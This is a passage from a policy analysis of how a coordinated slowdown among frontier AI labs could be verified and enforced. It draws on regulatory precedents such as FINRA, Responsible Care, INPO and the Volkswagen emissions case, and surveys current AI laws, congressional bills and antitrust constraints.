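Someone who works on a hidden project can tell an inspector which of 100 million chip-hours to check. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but are unsure how well they would work. That depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

The arithmetic is the same as for Stigler's secret discounts. If each person has a 1% chance of leaking, a project with 100 staff has a 63% chance of exposure, but one with ten staff has less than a 10% chance. AI agents could make exposure even less likely, because a lab needs fewer people for a secret project as agents take over more of the engineering.

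Whistleblowers need legal protection, but even without new laws, a standards body could run a confidential reporting channel, and evaluators could interview people from different teams about the same work to look for inconsistencies. Some reports will be mistaken, so the body should treat a report as a reason to check the lab's records, not as proof of a violation.

### Research that needs few chips

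Computing records are best at revealing large training runs and much worse at revealing research into better methods, which can matter just as much. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed to train a model by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Its inventors trained the larger model in their original paper in three and a half days on eight chips, a total of 672 chip-hours, which would be too little to notice in any lab's computing records today.

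Another reason AI-assisted research is hard to detect is that the chips do the same kind of computation when a model helps researchers design its successor as when it helps a customer write software. A sensor like Kimpson's, fitted to treat running a finished model as permitted work, would not flag the research.

Undeclared work could also use little computing. Suppose 50 researchers secretly used a restricted model, each using $600 of computing a day, the figure OpenAI reported for its median researcher. If a chip-hour cost $3, they would use about 10,000 chip-hours a day, or roughly 0.4 million over the six weeks in the example. That is 0.4% of the lab's total, far below a 6% margin of error.

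An inspector can therefore check a cap on training computation much more reliably than a limit on research. A cap on all research computing falls in between, since it restricts large experiments but not good ideas. A waiting period is the hardest to check this way, because a lab can break it without starting a new training run. Labs could agree to delay only training runs, but that would leave a stock of improved methods ready to use, which Lifland calls a "software overhang".

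Scher and colleagues would verify limits on research mainly through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. They think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They would also have inspectors examine permitted training runs for unfamiliar methods, which would be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research. Evaluators at a frontier lab could similarly ask which of a new model's methods were new and when the staff had developed them. By then, though, the lab would have had months to benefit from the research.

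## What self-regulators in other industries could see and compel

Evaluators inside a lab can ask when its staff developed a new method, but nothing in SAFA's reported plan would require the staff to answer. Private bodies have overseen brokers, chemical companies and nuclear plants for decades. Their records give some idea of what such a body can see, whether it can demand more information, and what happens to a member that refuses.

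### FINRA's power to demand records

FINRA, the model for Hassabis's standards body, is a private organisation, but most US brokers have to join it to do business. Thomas (2026) notes in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA and can cancel or rewrite its rules.

FINRA's main tool is Rule 8210. During an examination or investigation, the rule lets FINRA staff require a firm and the people who work there to supply information and testify under oath. Staff can also inspect and copy the firm's books, records and accounts. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 25-11* (2025) reminded members that the rule applies wherever in the world they are.

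FINRA cannot issue subpoenas, but according to the law firm Gray Reed's *Mr. Worldwide*, a firm that refuses a request or answers it untruthfully risks expulsion, and an individual risks a ban from the industry. An SEC order confirms that refusing is itself a violation, so FINRA need not prove that the missing records would have shown wrongdoing. The threat is credible, since from 2004 to 2008 FINRA and its predecessors expelled an average of 21 firms a year and banned 433 people, according to Bowsher, Brown and colleagues (2009), in *Report of the 2009 Special Review Committee on FINRA's Examination Program*.

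A similar rule would let a standards body ask for the logs of a restricted model whenever it had a reason to, without having to watch the lab continuously. A lab that withheld the logs would lose its right to sell.

### What Madoff did not show

Bowsher and colleagues, a committee of FINRA's public governors, investigated two frauds that FINRA had missed. In one, Bernard Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with later investors' money, and cost investors an estimated $64 billion. He also ran a legitimate brokerage from the same building. FINRA's *Testimony Before the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* states that FINRA or its predecessor had examined the brokerage at least every other year for 20 years.

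In 2007, one experienced examiner spent a week in Madoff's offices on the 18th and 19th floors. The investment business was on the 17th floor, which the internal staircase did not reach, and nobody told him it existed. When he asked for bank statements, the firm gave him those for the brokerage's accounts at one bank and left out those for the accounts at another bank, where it kept the investors' money. He checked the brokerage's capital of more than $543 million closely enough to find an error of $7,201.68, but his figures did not cover the undeclared investment business.

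Madoff's firm told FINRA that it had no customers, but in 2006 it had registered with the SEC as an investment adviser with about $17 billion under management. That filing could have helped FINRA's examiner, but it was not among the records Madoff supplied. Although FINRA ran the database that held the filing, the examiner did not have access to it.

Madoff was also paying a related firm, Cohmad, to bring in investors. Cohmad described the payments as fees for carrying out trades, which ought to vary with the number of trades, yet it received exactly $581,150.17 in each of eight months of 2005. FINRA's New York office assigned firms to examiners alphabetically, so different groups handled Cohmad and Madoff's firm.

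Bowsher and colleagues told FINRA to end its "virtual total reliance" on members' data and check some of it against outside sources, such as banks and independent auditors. But outside sources can also be unreliable. According to the SEC, Madoff's auditor signed reports on audits it had never carried out. The SEC's own examiners also missed the fraud, and a review for its inspector general, SEC (2009), found that they had not obtained independent trading data that would probably have exposed the fictitious trades. Government examiners can therefore rely too heavily on a firm's own data, just as private ones can. An evaluator at an AI lab would make the same mistake if it checked the lab's logs without asking its cloud providers for theirs.

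### Stanford's offshore bank

In the other fraud, Allen Stanford's brokerage sold certificates of deposit, a type of fixed-term savings product, issued by his bank in Antigua. Between 2003 and 2005, at least five sources warned FINRA's predecessor that these might be fraudulent, including the SEC, which sent a five-page letter. No single employee saw all the warnings. Staff in Dallas cut their investigation short because they doubted that the certificates counted as securities, and the brokerage received a $10,000 fine for its advertising.

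In 2008, FINRA examiners in Florida used Rule 8210 to ask Allen Stanford's brokerage what Stanford International Bank had invested in. The brokerage replied that the bank was a separate legal entity and sent them advertising material. The examiners got further by interviewing former employees and visiting six branches unannounced on the same day. They learned that only Stanford and one colleague knew where most of the money was. By the time the SEC shut the programme down in February 2009, investors had put about $7.2 billion into it.

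FINRA's rule covered the brokerage and some of its direct owners, but not its sister companies. A lab could exploit the same gap by moving restricted research to a subsidiary or a partner's data centre. A standards body could close much of this gap by holding each member responsible for its whole corporate group. It would also need one office to collect every tip about a lab, since a reporting channel is of little use if the reports are scattered.

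### Responsible Care

The US chemical industry tried self-regulation without anything like Rule 8210. Its trade association adopted a code called Responsible Care in 1989, after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The code contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Members assessed their own progress every year and sent the association the results, signed by the chief executive. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but by the late 1990s it had never done so.

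King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) tested whether the code worked, using the toxic emissions reports that US factories file with the Environmental Protection Agency. The sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 chemical firms from 1987 to 1996. The number of these firms that were members rose from 130 in 1990 to 160 in 1996.

A simple total would have treated a pound of arsenic like a pound of rubbing alcohol, so King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they were. A pound of the worst counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the mildest. Big factories also emit more than small ones, and some products are dirtier to make than others. For each year, they therefore estimated what a typical facility of a given size and type would emit, and compared each facility with that figure:

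relative emissions = actual emissions − predicted emissions

Each firm's score was the average of its facilities' scores, with larger facilities given more weight. A firm counted as improving if its score fell from one year to the next. Members improved more slowly than non-members. Emissions across the industry fell faster after 1990 than before, but the members' rate of improvement hardly changed.

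King and Lenox also ran a stricter test that in effect compares each firm with itself before and after it joined or left. This test also suggested that joining slowed improvement, but the result was not statistically significant, partly because few firms joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms did. So the study is good evidence that joining did not speed up improvement, but weaker evidence that joining slowed it down.

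It also found that firms with high emissions for their size and type were more likely to be members. King and Lenox suggest that the code worked as a smoke screen, because a dirty company that joined looked much like a clean one. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses this problem, known as adverse selection, along with moral hazard, where members stop trying once they have joined. A lab could similarly use SAFA to take credit for joining a slowdown while carrying on as before.

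The industry later accepted some outside checks. Its representative said in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that a new mandatory security programme included third-party verification. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* reports King's later view that effective programmes rely on outside pressure, such as the threat of government regulation, and on clear and impartial checks of compliance.

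### Nuclear operators and their regulator

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) can both inspect plants and compel operators to improve. US nuclear operators founded it in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, spend days on site watching people work, and INPO then rates the plant. It does not publish the ratings, but it shares them with the operators' chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant has to face peers who know its rating. The operators' mutual insurer requires its members to belong to INPO and takes the ratings into account when it sets premiums.

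Joseph Rees argues in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that INPO made nuclear power much safer. The operators were hostages in the sense that a serious accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. But Rees also credits the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which he calls the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that the NRC then made its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. INPO could be discreet with operators that cooperated because it could go to the NRC if one didn't.

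An accident at one AI lab can hurt the others, as it can among nuclear plant operators. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face became one of Amodei's two reasons for wanting the whole industry to slow down. King and Lenox think INPO's small membership was an advantage, and SAFA would also start small, with only three companies.

Unlike AI labs, nuclear operators faced limited competition because of government regulation. An operator could therefore spend an extra month on safety without losing customers to a faster rival, and it could let a rival's engineers walk around its plant. A lab could not safely let another lab's researchers read its logs, so SAFA would have to replace INPO's peer reviewers with outside evaluators, who have less practical experience of running a frontier lab.

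### Supervisors with desks at the bank

Amodei cites banking as a precedent for embedded evaluators. Government examiners work on site year-round at the largest US banks and have a legal right to look into all of a bank's affairs. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that these supervisors are there only because the government requires them, and that this kind of monitoring fails without the threat of large fines. He expects evaluators at AI labs either to earn a lab's salary at its investors' expense or to earn far less than the lab's employees and eventually apply to join them. He compares the arrangement to the energy company Enron's relationship with its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which approved Enron's accounts until Enron collapsed.

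METR takes no money from Anthropic for its evaluations, so the comparison with Arthur Andersen is unfair. The worry that evaluators will leave for better-paid jobs at the labs is more serious, though bank examiners face the same temptation to join the banks.

Even examiners with legal powers can miss a great deal. In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on derivatives trades in London, although dozens of federal examiners worked at the bank. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left figures on the portfolio's performance out of its regular reports, and that the examiners had not noticed. An evaluator who depends on a lab's weekly summary could likewise miss a model that the lab left out.

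### Volkswagen's diesel cars

A test of the finished product can fail even when the regulator has every legal power it needs. For years, US regulators approved Volkswagen's diesel cars on the basis of laboratory tests, in which a car runs on rollers through a standard pattern of speeds. Volkswagen wrote software that detected the test and turned the emissions controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving a few cars fitted with portable instruments.

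Hassabis wants his standards body to keep its tests secret, which would make this sort of deception harder. But a release test does not cover internal use, so a lab could break a waiting period without cheating on the test. Examining the logs of that use would be the equivalent of driving the car.

Volkswagen gave regulators innocent explanations for more than a year. It confessed in September 2015, after they made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models until it explained the results. Hassabis's body would have similar leverage if passing its tests became a condition of selling in the United States, but SAFA would not have that leverage.

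### Access and consequences

The last row of this table describes SAFA as it stood in the September reports.

| Body | What it could see | Could it demand more? | What a member that refused faced |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Members' records, offices and staff | Yes, but not from sister companies | Fines, suspension or expulsion from the business |
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Members' assessments of themselves | No | Expulsion in theory, gentle pressure in practice |
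| INPO | Plants in operation | Yes, in practice | Pressure from other chief executives, dearer insurance, a report to the NRC |
| Resident bank examiners | The bank's records and staff, all year | Yes, by law | Government penalties |
| US car regulators | Mainly cars in the laboratory | Yes, by law | No approval for new models |
| SAFA | Not settled | No announced power | No announced penalty |

Responsible Care had neither access nor a credible penalty, and it did not measurably improve its members' behaviour. FINRA and the bank examiners had both, and they failed mostly when they did not use them. Nobody looked up Madoff's SEC filing or asked for the figures missing from JPMorgan's reports. A standards body seems to need the power to demand evidence, a reason for members to comply, and staff suspicious enough to ask for what they haven't been shown.

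These cases are few and differ in many other ways. Nobody can know what INPO would have achieved without the NRC. More importantly, these bodies all oversaw conduct and safety, and none set the pace of its members' research. A broker does not usually give a rival a permanent lead by treating its customers honestly.

A waiting period is closer to these bodies' ordinary conduct rules than a cap on research computing, which has no real precedent among them. FINRA bars a broker that helps a company sell shares to the public for the first time from publishing research on that company for at least 10 days. Anthropic's 14-day rule is similar in form. But anyone can see when a broker publishes a report, whereas a lab that uses a model too early does so in private and for a much larger reward.

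### The argument over an industry body for AI

As described, SAFA is closer to Responsible Care than to FINRA, though its plan to set qualifications for independent auditors improves on self-assessment. Many critics doubt that an industry body is enough. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…*, Steele (2026) writes that self-regulators could be part of AI regulation but never all of it, and warns against a system that benefits a few established companies at the public's expense. Bill Gates has also said that self-regulation is not enough for AI, according to Stan. 李 quotes a more cynical view from someone who worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an earlier body founded by SAFA's three companies and Microsoft. This person thinks companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by setting up a new institution, whether or not it solves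 the problem.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, are more sympathetic to the FINRA model but think its success depends on details that its supporters have left open. They compare industry funding to the way companies paid agencies to rate their debt before the 2008 financial crisis. Labs currently grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time. The authors would therefore put multiyear funding and access to models, including internal ones, into the same agreement so that a lab could not quietly withdraw either. They would also keep industry money out of the work of defining what "safe" means.

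SAFA's choice of advisers could also create a conflict of interest. 李 reports that the working group's candidates for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, the chief executive of METR, though the group had not yet approached everyone on its list. Barnes knows as much as anyone about evaluating frontier models, but if she became an adviser, SAFA would get advice on auditors' qualifications from the head of an organisation that does this kind of work.

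The case for an industry body rests mainly on speed and expertise. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas argues that existing government systems are ill-suited to detecting the risks of frontier AI or judging the labs' safeguards, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) says that frontier AI moves faster than federal rulemaking.

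Thomas adds that good AI engineers cost roughly $1 million a year, which Congress will not pay civil servants but an industry-funded body could. He thinks members would also want the body to enforce its rules, because some lab always gains when a rival has to comply. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI*, an earlier version of the proposal, responds to the worry about industry influence. It argues that technology companies already shape AI policy through opaque lobbying, and that a self-regulator would replace this with a formal, public process.

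These are good arguments, and they apply to a slowdown in particular. People who have trained frontier models would revise the threshold for a waiting period faster and better than most officials would.

However, the body Thomas defends is very different from SAFA. Membership would be compulsory, independent governors would outnumber those from industry, and a government agency could impose its own rule if the body failed to produce an adequate one. A levy on companies that sell computing would fund the body, so no single lab could threaten its budget. Its staff would audit labs from data selection onwards, and even models meant only for internal use would have to pass safety tests. Thomas calls enforcement the least developed part of the existing proposals. Without compulsory membership and the agency, the body would keep its speed and expertise, but a lab that disliked a ruling could leave.

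### Penalties without a government

SAFA could create some penalties by contract. INPO's example suggests that members could agree in advance to let SAFA tell the government, their insurers and the other members if a lab refused a request for records. An honest lab would risk little, since SAFA could keep the records themselves confidential.

Members could also each pay a deposit that they would lose if an evaluator found a violation or if they refused to cooperate. In the earlier model of secret cheating, a lab that a rival catches loses only the future benefits of the agreement. If it also loses a deposit *F*, the minimum chance of detection per period becomes

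q ≥ (d − c) / (δ((c − p) / (1 − δ) + F))

In the worst case there, with *c* = 10, *d* = 30, *p* = 4 and *δ* = 0.5, the minimum detection probability was 3.33, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 1. A deposit of 100, equal to ten periods of honest payoff, lowers it to 0.36. A large enough penalty can therefore make up for fairly weak inspection, but not for a complete lack of it. Labs would also want a fair appeals process, because a false alarm would now be very expensive.

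Stock exchanges may offer another penalty, because they can remove companies that break their listing rules. That would matter to labs preparing to sell shares. On 1 December, Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026) announced proposals that would require annual independent examinations and public reports on companies' AI risk policies and safeguards. But a lab that disliked this exchange's rules could list on another, just as a lab that expected to break a slowdown agreement could refuse to pay SAFA's deposit.

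## Legal power to inspect, and the limits set by competition law

A government with the power to inspect internal models could supply the evidence that the standards body lacks. That power could also cover labs that refuse to pay SAFA's deposit, since they cannot opt out of a law. Several governments already have some right to know what happens inside frontier labs, though most of what they receive is reported by the labs themselves.

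### What labs must already disclose

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the most useful of these laws for internal models. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, whether or not the developer releases them. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including those from its own use of its models. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of how it assesses the risks from that internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

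Officials could learn from these summaries that a lab has a dangerous unreleased model, but the summaries would not help much in checking a slowdown. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A lab does not have to report when it began using a model for research or how much faster the research became. Officials cannot demand to test the model. The law also keeps the summaries out of public records, so rival labs would not see them.

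Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe the law as relying on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check what they say. They consider it a first step, and think California still has to build its capacity for outside assessment and respond to recursive self-improvement. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also defends starting with disclosure, because AI changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up.

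New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows California's model. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The European Union's AI Act gives officials much stronger powers. The European Commission can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model. If those are not enough, or if it suspects a serious risk, it can evaluate the model and may get access to its source code. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that training a model will take more than 10²⁵ operations, which they may learn before training ends.

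But these duties fall on companies that put models on the European market. The Act exempts research and development before that point, and its preamble suggests that a model used only for a company's internal processes usually falls outside the rules. A lab preparing a European release might have to discuss the model with the Commission months before release. If the lab kept the model for its own research, it could argue that the Commission had no authority to ask about it.

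In the United States, CAISI has no comparable power. Its predecessor signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. The agreements cover models intended for public release. Britain's AI Security Institute also relies on cooperation, and says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not wish to impose requirements on developers. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists gaps in British regulation that include statutory access to models, controls on internal deployment and training, and a power to stop.

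### The White House accord

The accord that Trump and six companies signed on 29 September covers more of development than Hassabis's essay did, at least on paper. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training as well as deployment.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
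3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

An auditor who took the first layer seriously would have to look at unreleased models, but the auditor reports to the company's board. The accord does not entitle the government or the other signatories to the findings. It also does not require the auditor to examine the company's pace of development, so a lab could pass every audit while using each new model for research on the day it was ready.

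The accord also creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei signed it but called it only "a start", whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as a solution.

On 3 December, the administration's AI task force and the six companies agreed on dates. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company must form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, but faces no penalty for missing the date. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also set a January date for board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Four weeks is enough time to sign a contract with an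 auditor, but it is less than the 11 weeks METR took to answer one question about Anthropic.

| Instrument | What triggers it | What the lab owes | Who receives it | Maximum penalty | Does it reach a model that is never released? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Training above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties on large developers | A framework, summaries of internal risk, incident reports | The public for the framework, state officials for the rest | $1 million per violation | Yes, through the lab's own summaries |
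| RAISE Act | Much the same, from January 2027 | A framework and incident reports | The public and a state office | $1 million, then $3 million | Partly |
| EU AI Act | Putting a model on the European market | Documents, and access for evaluation on demand | The European Commission | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Probably not, if the lab uses it only for research |
| CAISI agreements | The lab's consent | Access for testing | A federal office | None | Only if the lab offers it |
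| White House accord | The company's signature | Internal controls and an external audit | The company's board | None | Yes, but only the auditor and the company need know |

### Turning a promise into a legal duty

SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, and California's attorney general can sue those that do not. This requirement could help a slowdown more than the summaries could. If a lab wrote a 14-day waiting period into its framework, breaking that commitment could violate state law, and the attorney general could then use ordinary investigative powers to demand the logs.

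Each lab could do this on its own. It could change its framework, but it would have to publish the new version and the reasons for the change, so its rivals would find out.

A lab has 30 days after changing its framework to publish the change. It could therefore drop a 14-day waiting rule, use its new model immediately, and announce the change after the 14 days would have ended. A 90-day wait would be better protected, because rivals would learn of the change with two months left to respond. The lab could also argue that a rule about the pace of research is unrelated to catastrophic risk, although its framework must cover decisions about internal use. A $1 million penalty is also very small for a frontier lab.

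### Bills in Congress

Several federal bills would give outsiders far more access. Jay Obernolte, Lori Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, and it went to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Under that version, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the largest developers would have to retain a private verifier, licensed by the Commerce Department, with access at any time to unredacted records. Large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from internal use. Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

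If a verifier found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, deployment or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only on a new finding. Breaking an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

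This power could stop work inside a lab, but it is poorly suited to slowing several labs together. The Secretary would need to find that a particular model was about to contribute to a disaster, and the developer could challenge that finding in court. A general concern that research was moving too fast would not support such a finding.

Even the daily fines might not deter a lab that expected to win a decisive lead. Breaking a suspension order for 60 days would cost up to $600 million. Basu reports that OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion, so a secret advance that raised its value by 1% would be worth $14 billion. The threat of prison for executives would probably be a stronger deterrent.

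The SAFE AI Act is much closer to what a slowdown needs. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November, and Jacobs said that no industry gets to police itself (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A discussion draft followed about two weeks later. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. CAISI could also require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing a model. These powers would cover a rate limit and a cap on computing, two of the hardest slowdowns to arrange privately.

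Hashim and colleagues think its biggest problem is delay. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the other measures would wait 18 months. At METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of tasks models can complete would double five times during that wait, a 32-fold increase.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model and, like the FRONTIER Act, would rely on private verifiers. Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, which Hashim and colleagues consider the least prescriptive of the three bills because it sets no binding federal safety standards. None of the three would now override stronger state laws, though the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports.

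*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes another proposal, a September Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block models, and override state laws. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell released a framework that includes a role for federal testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

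*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy paper rather than a bill, proposes that federal agencies publish a scale of AI hazards within six months, with required safeguards at each level. The scale would be modelled on the Department of Energy's scale for nuclear hazards. Independent examiners would work inside the labs to check the safeguards, which the paper compares to Pentagon staff watching production inside weapons factories. Examiners with that kind of access could also check a waiting period quite easily, but somebody would have to add that task to their instructions.

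The labs want different things from Congress. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) supports compulsory CAISI testing before a model is released but would not let CAISI block the release. It also proposes that certified assessors periodically examine highly capable internal deployments and progress towards recursive self-improvement, and report their findings to CAISI. These examinations would supply much of the evidence that pre-release tests miss.

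Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk on the scale defined in SB 53, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Amodei's November principles, which include a waiting period and outside evaluators, are considerably stricter than the bill.

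None of these bills is law. Any that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

### Why rivals can't simply agree

The labs might prefer to make their own agreement in the meantime, but agreements of this kind are often illegal. The cartels that Stigler studied faced this problem as well as cheating.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or jointly cut output, without asking whether they did any harm. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against any benefits to it. A company convicted of a criminal violation can be fined $100 million or more, and its executives can be imprisoned for up to ten years. Private plaintiffs can claim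 three times their losses.

A coordinated slowdown is an agreement among competitors to improve their products more slowly. Governments have taken legal action against such agreements before. In 1969, the United States sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association, accusing them of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. The companies settled without admitting the charge. In 2021, the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler to limit how well their diesel cars cleaned exhaust gases, even though the three companies had not fixed prices. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the agreement.

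Those carmakers held back something good for the public, whereas the labs would be holding back something dangerous. That difference is morally important, but it might not be a legal defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. A lab that defended an agreement not to race by arguing that racing is dangerous would be making nearly the same argument.

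The labs would do better to argue that a slowdown is a safety standard. Industries write such standards all the time, and courts usually judge them by the rule of reason. A rule that every lab must spend two weeks testing a new model before using it for research would look much like an ordinary safety standard. It would not restrict prices, and the labs could still compete on everything else. A cap on research computing looks more like an agreed cut in output. So the legal risk is probably lowest for the slowdowns that gain the least time.

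Policing an agreement adds to the risk under competition law. To check one another, labs would want to know when a rival's next training run starts, how its models score and how it divides its computing. They would need the same information to stop competing. Requiring each lab to post a deposit, which it forfeits if it develops too fast, would strengthen a slowdown, but a well-run cartel would discipline its members the same way. The accord's signatories have promised to meet regularly to set standards, and their lawyers will presumably want to control the agenda.

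A lab is free to slow down alone, as Anthropic did when it postponed its pretraining run. Publicly offering to slow down if others do the same carries slightly more legal risk. In 2006, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper inserts, whose chief executive had told investors the terms on which it would end a price war with its only rival. A safety pledge is very different from that offer, and a proposal for a new law is even more different, since antitrust law lets competitors lobby the government together.

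### An independent collector

The legal risk would be lower if an outside evaluator such as METR collected the labs' records and passed on only its verdicts, because rivals would learn almost nothing that could help them coordinate prices or research.

Rivals can learn a little about a lab's best model even from a pass-or-fail result. If the standards body confirms that the model scores below 160, they have an upper limit, and if it also reports whether the score is below 155 and 150, they can narrow the range. The body should therefore fix its thresholds in advance and not let members request new ones.

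Sending information through a third party also doesn't make an exchange lawful. In 2024, the US government sued RealPage, whose software recommended rents using private data from competing landlords. For years, federal agencies' guidance for health care treated some surveys as safe if a third party ran them, the data was more than three months old, and each published figure combined data from at least five companies, with none contributing more than 25%. The agencies withdrew that guidance in 2023. SAFA's three founders could not have met the five-company condition anyway, and three-month-old data would be useless for checking a 14-day wait.

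The more serious limitation is that using a collector addresses only the exchange of information. If the agreement to slow down is itself illegal, having METR check it will not make it legal.

### Government supervision

Government encouragement, even a "morally binding" accord with the president, is unlikely to protect labs from antitrust liability if they agree to slow down. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their scheme to support prices. The Supreme Court held that even tacit approval from officials would not have protected them, because Congress had specified how to obtain immunity and the companies had not followed that procedure.

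Real government supervision can protect an agreement among competitors from antitrust law. In 1975, the Supreme Court let the New York Stock Exchange's members fix their commissions because Congress had given the SEC power over those rates and the SEC had used it. A body like the one Thomas proposes, with an agency that can review and replace its rules, would have a similar argument. SAFA would not have this argument as long as it operates without government oversight.

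States can also shield private conduct from federal antitrust law if they adopt a clear policy and actively supervise how companies carry it out. In a 2015 case about North Carolina's dental board, most of whose members were practising dentists, the Supreme Court held that a board controlled by competitors needs this supervision even if it is formally a state agency. If California authorised SAFA to set waiting periods, state officials would probably have to review each rule, and it is unclear how much review would satisfy a court.

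A quicker option is to ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. A favourable letter would reassure the labs' lawyers, but the department could later change its mind. The letter would not prevent a suit by a customer, competitor or state, or an investigation in Europe.

### A statutory exemption

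Congress could exempt a slowdown from US antitrust law. It has granted narrow exemptions before. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, for example, let companies exchange information about cyber threats without antitrust liability. In June, OpenAI asked for similar legal certainty for sharing information such as threat intelligence, evaluation methods, lessons from incidents and best practices. An exemption limited to those examples would protect labs that compared safety tests but not labs that agreed to train more slowly. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* went further, calling for collective action among labs and for governments to help with monitoring and coordination, but it left the details of pacing for later.

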